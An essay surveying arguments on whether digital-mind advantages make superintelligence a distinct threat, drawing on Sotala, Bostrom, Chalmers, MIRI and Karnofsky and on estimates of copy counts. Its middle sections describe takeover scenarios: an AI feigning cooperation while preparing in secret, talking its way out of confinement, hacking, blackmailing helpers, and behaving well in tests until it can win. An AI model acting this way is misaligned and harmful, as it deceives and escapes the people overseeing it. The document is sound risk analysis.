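# Do the Advantages of Digital Minds Make Superintelligence a Different Threat from Human-Level AI?

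## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the advantages of running on a computer

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. It may be an AI designed by engineers or, in principle, an upload, which is a working copy of a human brain. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Since the 1990s, writers on the future of AI have argued that such a mind would have advantages no brain can have, because its owners could speed it up, copy it, pass what one copy learns to the rest, and rewrite it. Some expect these advantages to lead to superintelligence and a new kind of danger. Others think that AIs no smarter than people would be dangerous enough in large numbers, and still others think the advantages are smaller than they look.

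### The human level and what lies above it

An AI is human-level if a single running copy does most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. A copy is one running instance of a model, and a company can run many at once from the same stored file. The industry usually calls human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is an AI system, possibly made up of many copies, that far exceeds large groups of human experts at nearly all intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) wrote for Google DeepMind, uses similar definitions but sets the human level at the median person.

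The philosopher Nick Bostrom once set a lower bar for superintelligence, requiring only an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, 1998). He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A million copies of one AI are hard to classify under this definition, because they form a collective as science does, but any one of them could hold a conversation. Genewein and colleagues resolve this by counting such a collective as a single system.

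The threshold for human-level AI is harder to set, because current models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores models on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

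That score is now dated, but AI performance is still uneven. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the company's president said that for him AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whether an AI counts as human-level therefore depends a good deal on whether we judge the model alone or together with its surrounding software. It also depends on how reliable the AI must be. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, Astra can work alone for 12 hours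 if a 50% success rate is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the user wants 80%.

The business professor Ethan Mollick calls the result "Jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a small keyboard with no public instructions and asking for a games console. The model worked out the controls and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. It also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. But its first version of the course was accurate and dull, and the model did not identify the problem until Mollick complained. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares abilities more systematically across a range of systems and finds that language and stored knowledge are among their strongest,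 while planning actions and keeping track of objects out of sight are among their weakest.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single score with separate tests of ten mental faculties, comparing a system with a sample of human adults on each. A system above the median on all ten would have a strong claim to be at the human level, and would very probably be far above the median on several. Genewein and colleagues also conclude that the first human-level AI will already be superhuman at many tasks. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that "the human level is an arbitrary point". It is still a useful point for an argument about threats, though no real system is likely to be exactly at the human level on every faculty.

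### Sotala's four groups

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) is the fullest early survey of the advantages. It sorts them into hardware, self-improvement, cooperation, and human handicaps.

**Hardware.** Unlike a person, who is stuck with one brain, a digital mind can move to a better computer. The most obvious gain is serial speed, which is how fast one copy thinks, step after step, compared with a person. A mind with twice our serial speed would do two seconds' worth of human thinking every second. Sotala stresses that small advantages accumulate. A 10% speed advantage is worth more than an extra month every year, which he thinks would be enough to beat any rival with equal skills and resources.

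More processors speed up only parallel work, which many processors or many copies can do at the same time, so they do not automatically bring more serial speed. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, *n* processors finish the job 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one processor. If nine tenths of a job can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it about 9.9 times as fast, and no number of processors can do better than ten. Sotala sees two ways the extra processors could still help. People tend to use them to solve larger problems rather than to get quicker answers, and inside a mind they might work like a larger working memory, letting the mind weigh more considerations at once.

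**Self-improvement.** A mind with access to its own code could alter it, or test changes on thousands of copies and delete the ones that turned out worse. It might start by improving its algorithms. Sotala reports that performance on one benchmark problem in production planning improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with faster hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. A digital mind might also design new mental modules, perhaps including one for reading computer code, which humans lack although they have dedicated machinery for recognising faces and understanding speech. It could edit its motivation too. An AI need not have boredom built in, and an upload could go back to a copy saved while it was fresh. But a mind that can edit itself also risks what writers on AI call wireheading, in which it changes itself so that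 its goals only seem to be achieved.

**Cooperation.** Raising and training a human worker takes two or three decades, while a digital mind can put a second copy to work wherever a computer is available. Sotala estimated that a mind as good at hijacking computers as the best criminals of 2012 might run 12,000 copies of itself if computers were a hundred times more powerful than they were then. Copies could also work together unusually well. Members of large human groups are tempted to free ride because they benefit from the common effort whether or not they contribute, but minds without self-interest would not have this temptation. Copies of one mind should also misunderstand each other less because they share the same concepts. Once one copy has mastered a skill, the others could receive it without training, at least if skills can be separated from the rest of the mind.

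Sotala calls the extreme case perfect cooperation, and it is the most doubtful item in the group. Danaher, who reviewed the survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wondered whether any very capable mind might find some capacity for self-interest useful.

**Human handicaps.** The last group concerns human weaknesses. People tend to replace a hard question, such as how much a company will grow in five years, with an easier one, such as how fast it has grown so far. They may also come to believe what is socially convenient, and they picture other minds as human, which would make them poor at predicting digital ones. Sotala suggested in 2012 that an AI might never have such biases. That is harder to assume now that the leading AIs learn mostly from what people have written.

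### What the advantages depend on

Almost every advantage in the survey depends on one of two conditions. The first is the supply of hardware, which speed and copying need directly and most of the others benefit from. Sotala therefore worries about a hardware overhang, in which far more computing power exists than a newly developed AI needs, so that many or fast copies can run at once. This happens when software lags behind hardware. If researchers find the right program late, the computers to run many copies of it will already exist, and a mind that matches one person on its first day may be a large population shortly afterwards.

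Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of that supply in terms of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. For every copy that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive. They warn that every factor is uncertain and that future models may each need far more computing power, which would reduce the number of copies.

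The second condition is that minds are easy to understand and change. Adding new modules and transferring skills depend on this, as do perfect cooperation and freedom from bias, to varying degrees. Sotala leaves open whether general intelligence rests on a compact theory, like relativity, or is a collection of special tricks with no simple way to improve the whole. Today's models are closer to the second. Engineers know every line of the program that runs a language model, but the model's abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training, which no one can yet read like a design document. Sotala points out that blind search through variations is still possible, though slower.

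### Bostrom's list and DeepMind's table

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Five concern hardware: faster components, faster signals between them, room for more of them, larger memory, and reliability together with long life and extra sensors. The other five concern software: editing, copying, shared goals, shared memories, and new modules. The list overlaps heavily with Sotala's, but Bostrom spends more time on physics. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second at most, while light in a cable is over a million times faster, so a computer can be far larger than a brain and still work as one unit. Bostrom also describes a billion copies synchronising their memories every hour, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned. He adds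 that this needs a common format for memories, which the first uploads would lack.

The same book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to it, sets them out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that divides into parts.
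- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

The third form, quality of thought, matters most for any claim about a difference in kind, and it is also the hardest to measure. It means what a mind can work out at all, however much time or however many copies it has. The guide uses an internet search to show how the other two forms differ. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide also notes that there is no obvious way to multiply quality by ten. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, so all three could reach the same results.

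DeepMind's 2026 table has six entries: speed of input and output, internal processing speed, working memory and memorisation, independence from any particular machine, exact copying, and the sharing of experience between copies. The table omits shared goals and the power to redesign oneself, which appear on both older lists. Genewein and colleagues wanted properties that grow with computing power, and buying more chips does not give copies a common purpose. They treat self-improvement elsewhere, as one of four routes from the human level to superintelligence. They also mention drawbacks of digital minds, which the older lists mostly leave out. Analogue computation, which brains use, could in principle use less energy. Humans may also benefit in part from the narrow channel of speech and hearing, if it forces them to form compact ideas about the world.

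A good part of all this is no longer hypothetical.

| Advantage | Chief condition | Models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reading, large memory | Hardware | Present. A model takes in several books in seconds and has memorised large parts of the internet |
| Copying, pausing and restoring | Hardware | Present |
| Moving to another machine | Hardware | Present, where the other machine is powerful enough |
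| Serial speed | Hardware and cost | Partial. Models write much faster than people, but by a modest factor beside the ratio of chip speed to neuron speed |
| Sharing what one copy learns | Ease of modification | Partial. Copies can pool what they learn during training, but the notation that Astra invents in one task is lost to the next |
| Redesigning itself | Ease of modification | Partial. AI has begun to automate AI research, but a change to a model mostly means more training |
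| Common goals among copies | Ease of modification | Unsettled |
| Freedom from human biases | Ease of modification | Doubtful for models that learn from human writing |

A billion copies that synchronise every hour would be formidable, but only if each could retain what it learns on the job, an ability for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points. Pooling the copies' experience may also not be enough, because, as Genewein and colleagues note, watching a record of someone else's decisions can be too little to learn how to make them.

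### Why a chip's clock does not measure thought

The most quoted number in this literature is ten million, from the first item on Bostrom's list. It is the ratio between a microprocessor's speed, about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), and a neuron's maximum firing rate, about 200 times a second (200 Hz). Bostrom used it to argue, correctly, that a brain cannot run through many steps in sequence and has to do most of its work in parallel. Others have misread it as the factor by which an AI would outthink a person.

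A tick of a chip's clock is too short for any useful piece of thinking. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) calculates how fast a language model runs on the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI. Fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. Multiplying two large tables of numbers, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds when the chip is used efficiently. A typical model has around 100 layers with two such multiplications in each, done one after another. Each token (a word or piece of a word) therefore takes 200 multiplications, or 20 milliseconds, so the model produces 50 tokens a second.

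Each token depends on the ones before it, so generating *n* tokens takes *n* sequential steps however much parallel hardware is available, as *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains. The same chips can serve many users in those 20 milliseconds, but this does not make a single copy faster.

Comparing a chip's clock rate with a neuron's firing rate is also misleading because a neuron does more in one firing than a transistor does in one switch. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) finds that reproducing the responses of a single human neuron takes a deeper or more sophisticated artificial network than reproducing those of a rat neuron. Fast components also do not guarantee fast thought. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second,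 although the senses take in at least a billion. If neuron speed does not explain the pace of human thought, we cannot work out how fast an AI would think by dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate.

Fifty tokens is about 20 words, and a quick typist types perhaps one word a second, so on those 2024 figures the advantage in writing speed was around twentyfold. That advantage depends on the technology and budget. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) treats serial speed as something a provider can buy at a higher cost per token, within limits set by arithmetic, memory and networks. *llms can be faster* points to specialised chips that already generate text with much less delay, and argues that no law of nature limits a human-level AI to human speed. In the discussion under the clock-speed article, an engineer calculated that dedicated circuits could run a model a million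 times faster than a brain, using some 300,000 times more silicon. The article's author replied that signals would take too long to cross that much silicon, and called the whole idea speculative.

The ratio can support a claim about what is physically possible. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* uses it this way, arguing that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if imitating one firing of a neuron took a thousand transistor operations in a row. The page doesn't forecast how fast any particular machine will be. Anyone whose argument depends on a ten-thousandfold speedup rather than a twentyfold one has to explain what hardware would provide it.

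### The question

Sotala closes his survey with an objection from Bach, who argued that corporations, governments and universities are already agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would make them stronger without changing them qualitatively. Sotala answers that an organisation can add people but cannot make them think faster or design new faculties for them, and that it grows less efficient as it gets larger. This is a good answer, but much of it applies equally to human-level AI, since an AI no cleverer than a capable person could also run fast and in many copies. Superintelligence would be a different kind of threat if it posed a danger that no number of human-level copies could pose at any speed, or if it defeated defences that hold against them. Otherwise it would be a larger threat of the same kind.

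## The case that superintelligence is a threat of its own kind

People who hold this view expect human-level AI, which they do not consider safe either, to be a short stage on the way to something far more powerful. The philosopher David Chalmers made the most careful argument for this claim. They also think this successor will stand to us roughly as we stand to other animals, a claim Nick Bostrom argued most carefully, and that our methods for keeping AI in check will have to work on it the first time, a point the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has pressed hardest. Some steps in this case do not depend on a mind better than any human one, because they apply just as well to a large number of fast human-level copies.

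### From Good's machine to Chalmers's three premises

The idea dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as quoted by Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) explained how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

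This argument starts from a machine that is already smarter than every human. Good only guessed at how we would get there from the human level. A speaker on British television had remarked that nobody needs a machine with ordinary human intelligence, since it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that the machine could probably be ultraintelligent for double the cost. He gave no reason, and double the money might equally buy two machines of ordinary intelligence.

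Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the idea into an argument whose premises a critic can reject one at a time. He reserves the word superintelligence for AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is a steeper requirement than outperforming large groups of experts. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
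3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.

By "soon" he means within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing stops people or AIs from using their ability to build intelligent systems.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, and we should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, people are arguing about whether it has arrived, so this premise needs little defence.

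The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if we can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy only matches the original brain more closely. Machine learning, which produced today's models, is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

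To reject the premise, a critic would have to say that human intelligence is at or near a maximum, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a reason to doubt that we are near a maximum. The birth canal limited the size of human brains, because a wider one would have interfered with walking upright. But developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

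Good's argument returns in the third premise. Suppose the first AI above the human level is δ times as intelligent as its designers, and each generation can build a successor that improves on it by the same ratio. Generation *n* is then δⁿ times as intelligent as the original designers. With a gain of 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. This works only if more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, and there is no intelligence explosion. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because modest differences between people already make a large difference to what they design, as when Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed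 nothing of importance.

A percentage gain in intelligence means little, however, until we know what it enables a system to do. The same series of machines can look explosive on one scale and steady on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without referring to intelligence. This version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second that increases with it and that we care about, such as doing science or waging war.

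Chalmers allows for obstacles at each point. Perhaps no ability can amplify itself for long, because of an upper limit or diminishing returns. Programming might improve without improving much else. Or people, or the AIs themselves, might be able to build superintelligence but not do so, because of a disaster, a lack of resources, or a decision not to. He thinks the last of these, a matter of motivation, is the most likely obstacle.

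Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence, so his conclusion is about quality of thought, as a difference in kind requires. But much of the progress toward superintelligence could happen without designers who think better than humans. Human-level researchers, whether people or machines, by definition take the step from human-level AI to something better. Beyond that, he notes, a large increase in speed could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if the gains in intelligence dwindled. Only the proportionality thesis needs designers who do better because they are more intelligent, and researchers use models of self-improvement to try to estimate how strong that effect is. The argument also does not show that superintelligence would be dangerous. Chalmers mentions a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race as possible results, and does not say which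 is more likely.

### The chimpanzee analogy

Most writers use human history to connect intelligence with power. Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He attributes this to a modest human advantage in general intelligence, which led people to develop language, technology and complex societies. He also uses chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants to illustrate quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the view to international relations and suggests frogs or fieldmice instead. It treats the loss of control to a superintelligent agent as a new risk, unlike the older dangers of an arms race, because the winner might be the AI rather than any country.

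An obvious objection is that the analogy confuses individual intelligence with accumulated culture. A person alone in a forest, without tools or teaching, is not much of a threat to gorillas. Humans threaten them with rifles, chainsaws and farms, which no individual invented from nothing. Bostrom's figures on economic growth support the objection. In early prehistory, humanity took around a million years to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive. By 5000 BC that took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. Human brains can hardly have changed enough since 5000 BC to explain the drop from two centuries to ninety minutes. Most of our power over gorillas therefore came long after the difference in brains arose.

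Bostrom replies that other animals could not have done the same. He agrees that technological civilisation would be impossible without our advantage in collective intelligence. But small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the distinctively human abilities, while chimpanzees and dolphins do not acquire them even with intensive human training. Ants do not acquire them either, though they live in large, orderly societies. Something about the human brain makes it possible to accumulate culture.

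The reply is convincing about chimpanzees, but it weakens the analogy as an argument about AI. If the decisive step was gaining the ability to accumulate culture, human-level AI has already taken it. Such an AI starts with most of what people have written down and could add to it quickly. Superintelligence would differ in kind from human-level AI only if there is another step of comparable importance beyond human level.

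Bostrom argues that there could be a second step. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, although their minds are normal in most other ways. Cases like this show that some talents depend on specialised brain circuits and not just on general processing power. There may therefore be talents that no human has, and a mind with one as useful as language would be superintelligent. He expects such a mind to solve problems whose parts are so interdependent that nobody can solve or check them piece by piece, perhaps including some problems of strategy. His argument supports the possibility of a second step but is not evidence that one exists.

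MIRI prefers a comparison with armies to one with animals. It expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity through better technology, as a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one. But people in both centuries have the same kind of brain. The modern army's advantage comes from a thousand years of accumulated knowledge, and copies of a human-level AI could in principle gain a similar advantage if they were numerous and fast enough.

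### Cognitive superpowers

Bostrom explains how a superintelligence could turn thought into control of the world by listing six tasks that would matter in a takeover. He calls a sufficiently outstanding ability at any of them a superpower. He uses tasks because we would learn very little from a score. Even if we knew that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do. The last column below gives a rough judgement of whether many fast human-level copies could do the same work.

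| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Are speed and numbers enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Raising its own intelligence | Probably, at least at first, since human-level researchers do this work now |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opponents | Doubtful. Bostrom thinks a crowd of human-like minds might lack it |
| Persuasion | Recruiting helpers, talking its way out of confinement | Enough to find a gullible helper, perhaps not to win over a wary guard |
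| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power, seizing infrastructure | Largely, since many copies can search for flaws at once |
| Technology | Building weapons and surveillance systems | For research that divides into parts |
| Economic work | Earning money to buy hardware and influence | Yes |

An AI with one of these superpowers could acquire the others. If it excelled at AI research but lacked social skills, it could design them for itself. If it excelled at strategy, it could get itself into a position where human programmers would choose to improve it. Bostrom is unsure whether an AI could have some of the superpowers for long without gaining the rest. He suspects that even one of them requires something close to general intelligence.

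This argument assumes that the AI has enough time. Bostrom grants that humanity could eventually reach everything a superintelligence could, provided we can build one, but he thinks a superintelligence would get there much sooner. The argument also assumes weak opposition. An agent without rivals can develop whatever it lacks, but among rivals its power depends on how its abilities compare with theirs. So *Superintelligence* describes an AI that has no peers yet. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, likewise treats the superpowers as relative to the other agents nearby, so hacking would not be a superpower if the defenders had AIs that were just as good at it.

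Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can improve itself. It then becomes better at AI design than they are, prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and finally acts openly once it no longer needs to hide. Bostrom illustrates this with a story from Yudkowsky in which an AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into primitive molecular machines. The AI orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories and persuades, pays or blackmails someone into mixing them, and the primitive machines then build better ones.

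By Bostrom's own account, only the protein design and the later molecular engineering in this story need more than human intelligence. Swindlers already find gullible people on the internet, and a human thought up the plan. AI has since overtaken people at predicting the structure of proteins, and MIRI cites this as a case where AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals. A human-level AI could use such a program as a tool, as a biologist would. That leaves the molecular machines, which might need a better mind or just a very long research programme.

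In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) criticise the founders of AI companies for assuming that they would control a superintelligence's powers. In their own scenario, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises, a superintelligence releases a seemingly mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, and humanity then turns to the superintelligence for cures. Designing the virus would take exceptional skill in biology, but the AI's power afterwards comes from people needing its help.

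Bostrom warns against fixating on the details of any such story, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any we can think of. That is reasonable, but it means scenarios cannot settle whether quality of thought matters, since a plan that people invented and can follow is not an example of thinking beyond human reach.

MIRI's minimum case avoids this problem. MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, and the speed is far above the roughly twentyfold advantage that ordinary language models had over humans in writing speed in 2024. Still, the case doesn't depend on any thought that a human could not have. MIRI calls it a minimum because digital minds should also be able to think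 better than people. But if the minimum is enough to destroy humanity, as MIRI believes, better thinking would only increase a danger that exists without it.

### The single critical attempt

The remaining argument is about what people can learn in advance. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He argues that people won't have a century and unlimited retries to solve alignment, the task of giving AI the goals its developers intend, though he does not say the problem is beyond human science. For decades researchers built neural networks with a fragile mathematical function before they adopted a far simpler one that works better. He expects the first attempt at aligning a superintelligence to rely on the equivalent of the fragile function.

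Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower them. When such a system misbehaves, they notice and correct it. Eventually they build a system that could overpower them if its goals were wrong, and a failure may then leave no one to correct it. The methods therefore have to work in a situation where no one has tried them. MIRI compares this to giving people power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power.

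A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that gradual progress, in which each system is only slightly stronger than the last, does not remove the need to generalise from failures people can observe to failures that kill the observers. One of MIRI's defenders made the same point with an analogy in a debate under the LessWrong forum's copy of *The Problem*. If a city raises a dragon, then however slowly it grows, its keepers will one day have to rely on what they learned when it was small, because by then it can burn the city down.

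The main critic in the LessWrong debate accepted that the two situations differ but denied that this alone makes failure likely. The critic noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and argued that to show a safety method will fail, one has to name the difference that will break it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in the same debate, agrees that alignment must succeed on the first critical try but rejects the claim that earlier experiments and failures can teach us nothing about it.

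MIRI's defender replied with a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change when AI becomes able to take over the world. Perhaps twelve of them have already appeared in a milder form, and clever researchers foresee another six. The remaining six are surprises, and one may be enough to cause disaster. The critic thought the most worrying change was that an AI working against its developers may behave well until it can succeed. But an AI could begin scheming well before it could take over the world, and the critic saw no particular reason why methods that had prevented scheming until then should fail just when a takeover became possible.

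I think the critic has the stronger logical argument, because the tally depends on assuming the surprises it is meant to establish.

But developers cannot easily collect the evidence that would prove the critic right, because an AI that knows it is being tested and that it could not win has little reason to misbehave. A commenter on *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* makes this point in reply to the AI company Mechanize, which complained that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The commenter explains why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, but does not resolve Mechanize's complaint.

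According to a Lawfare review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave several questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. In the LessWrong debate, one critic estimated that three years with roughly human-level AIs would make a takeover about a third as likely, though the analysis would become much more complicated. MIRI's defender doubted that the companies would use the time well, and noted that current models already misbehave in ways their developers have not fixed, yet no one has halted development.

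None of this requires the dangerous system to be more intelligent than every human. The critical attempt comes when AI is able to win, and a large enough population of human-level copies might reach that point before a superintelligence does. Human-level systems could also wait for the right moment, since, as MIRI remarks, even fairly unintelligent people can act nice until they have a chance to seize power. But a more intelligent system would widen the gap between tests and a real attempt to take power, because it could recognise tests that would fool a person and find attacks the testers had not imagined. Human-level copies would be more likely to make mistakes, and if a few moved too early and failed, people would have a warning and a chance to try again.

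## The case that human-level AI in large numbers is threat enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, would not count on that second chance. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity, because they could soon outnumber us and control more resources than we do. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing all of us. He doesn't dispute Bostrom's account of cognitive superpowers, which he expects many readers to find convincing, but he thinks we would be in trouble even if AIs had no such powers.

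### The argument

Karnofsky imagines AI systems with human-like skill at research and planning that all want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it. He assumes this hostility so that he can ask whether AIs would win a conflict before asking why they would start one. Each system could do whatever a person can do from a computer, but none would have a body. The developer of the first such system could immediately run a huge number of copies, since training a model takes far more computing power than running it. The copies could then earn money and rent hardware for more copies, and look for ways to use less computing power so that the same hardware could run more of them. Karnofsky thinks each might have the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader, and that together they could end up with an economy at least as large as the human one.

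Karnofsky asks us to picture highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as we are and multiplying fast, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a large population of AIs for the same reason, even if the AIs have no bodies.

### Three hundred million copies

The number of copies comes from a simple formula:

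copies = training compute / (operations per second for one copy × running time)

Karnofsky takes his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated what human-level AI would require partly by comparing it with the brain. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same number of operations used in training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is enough to run about 320 million copies for a year each.

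Karnofsky calls this over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The last comparison understates their labor, because copies don't need sleep or weekends. Each would work 168 hours a week to a full-time employee's 40, so 320 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees.

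In a footnote, Karnofsky explains that he chose inputs under which human-level AI arrives fairly early, around 2036. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and that the training run is about ten times as large as she expected to be possible by then. Each choice raises the number of copies. With her central estimate of the compute per copy and the same training run, there would be only 32 million. He nevertheless says that her central assumptions as a whole would give a higher number, and he is right, because they make human-level AI much harder to train. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 comparison of several such estimates, quotes a figure that implies her median for training was about 10³⁵ operations. Anyone with enough compute for that training run could run some three trillion copies, even if each took ten times the compute Karnofsky assumes.

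The harder human-level AI is to train, the more hardware its developer will have when it succeeds, and the more copies it can run. If AI reached the human level in 2026, as OpenAI's president believes, it did so with much less computing power than Karnofsky assumed. *Counting AGIs* projects that the largest training run of 2026 will use about 10²⁷ operations. By Karnofsky's formula, that developer could run about 320,000 copies for a year. His estimate of hundreds of millions applies if human-level AI arrives later.

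The number of copies also depends on how long training takes. A training run usually lasts about 100 days, and the same machines can run copies of the model afterwards. If the 10³⁰ operations took 100 days, those machines could run about 1.2 billion copies at once, nearly four times Karnofsky's number.

### What real hardware could run

Estimates based on actual chips and models don't require guessing how much computing a brain does. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, calculated that in 2025 OpenAI's hardware could do the work of about 7 million people, though only on tasks that its models could already perform. GPT-5 was producing roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI converted into workers using two estimates of how many tokens make up a person's working day. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through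 about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on programming tasks that take a person an hour, which would make it equal to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

The institute's final estimate ranges from 400,000 to 300 million workers. Karnofsky's method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000, so it may well underestimate what language models can do.

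More recently, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the AI hardware produced worldwide from 2025 through 2027. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model, so it corresponds to a copy. Because a shortage of fast memory limits the production of AI chips, Li and Bye used memory shipments to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's best models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, about 1.9 billion agents would work the hours of 8 billion employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, treats the DeepSeek estimate as the upper bound.

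Karnofsky's population could therefore exist almost a decade before his date, if today's agents count as human-level. But this hardware belongs to many companies, and delays in building data centres could leave some of it idle. Working the same number of hours also doesn't guarantee work of the same quality.

| Estimate | Hardware | Basis for one copy | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | One developer, about 2036 | A tenth of Cotra's central estimate | 320 million |
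| *Counting AGIs* | One developer, 2030 | Running costs rise in proportion to training compute | 8,000 to 90,000 |
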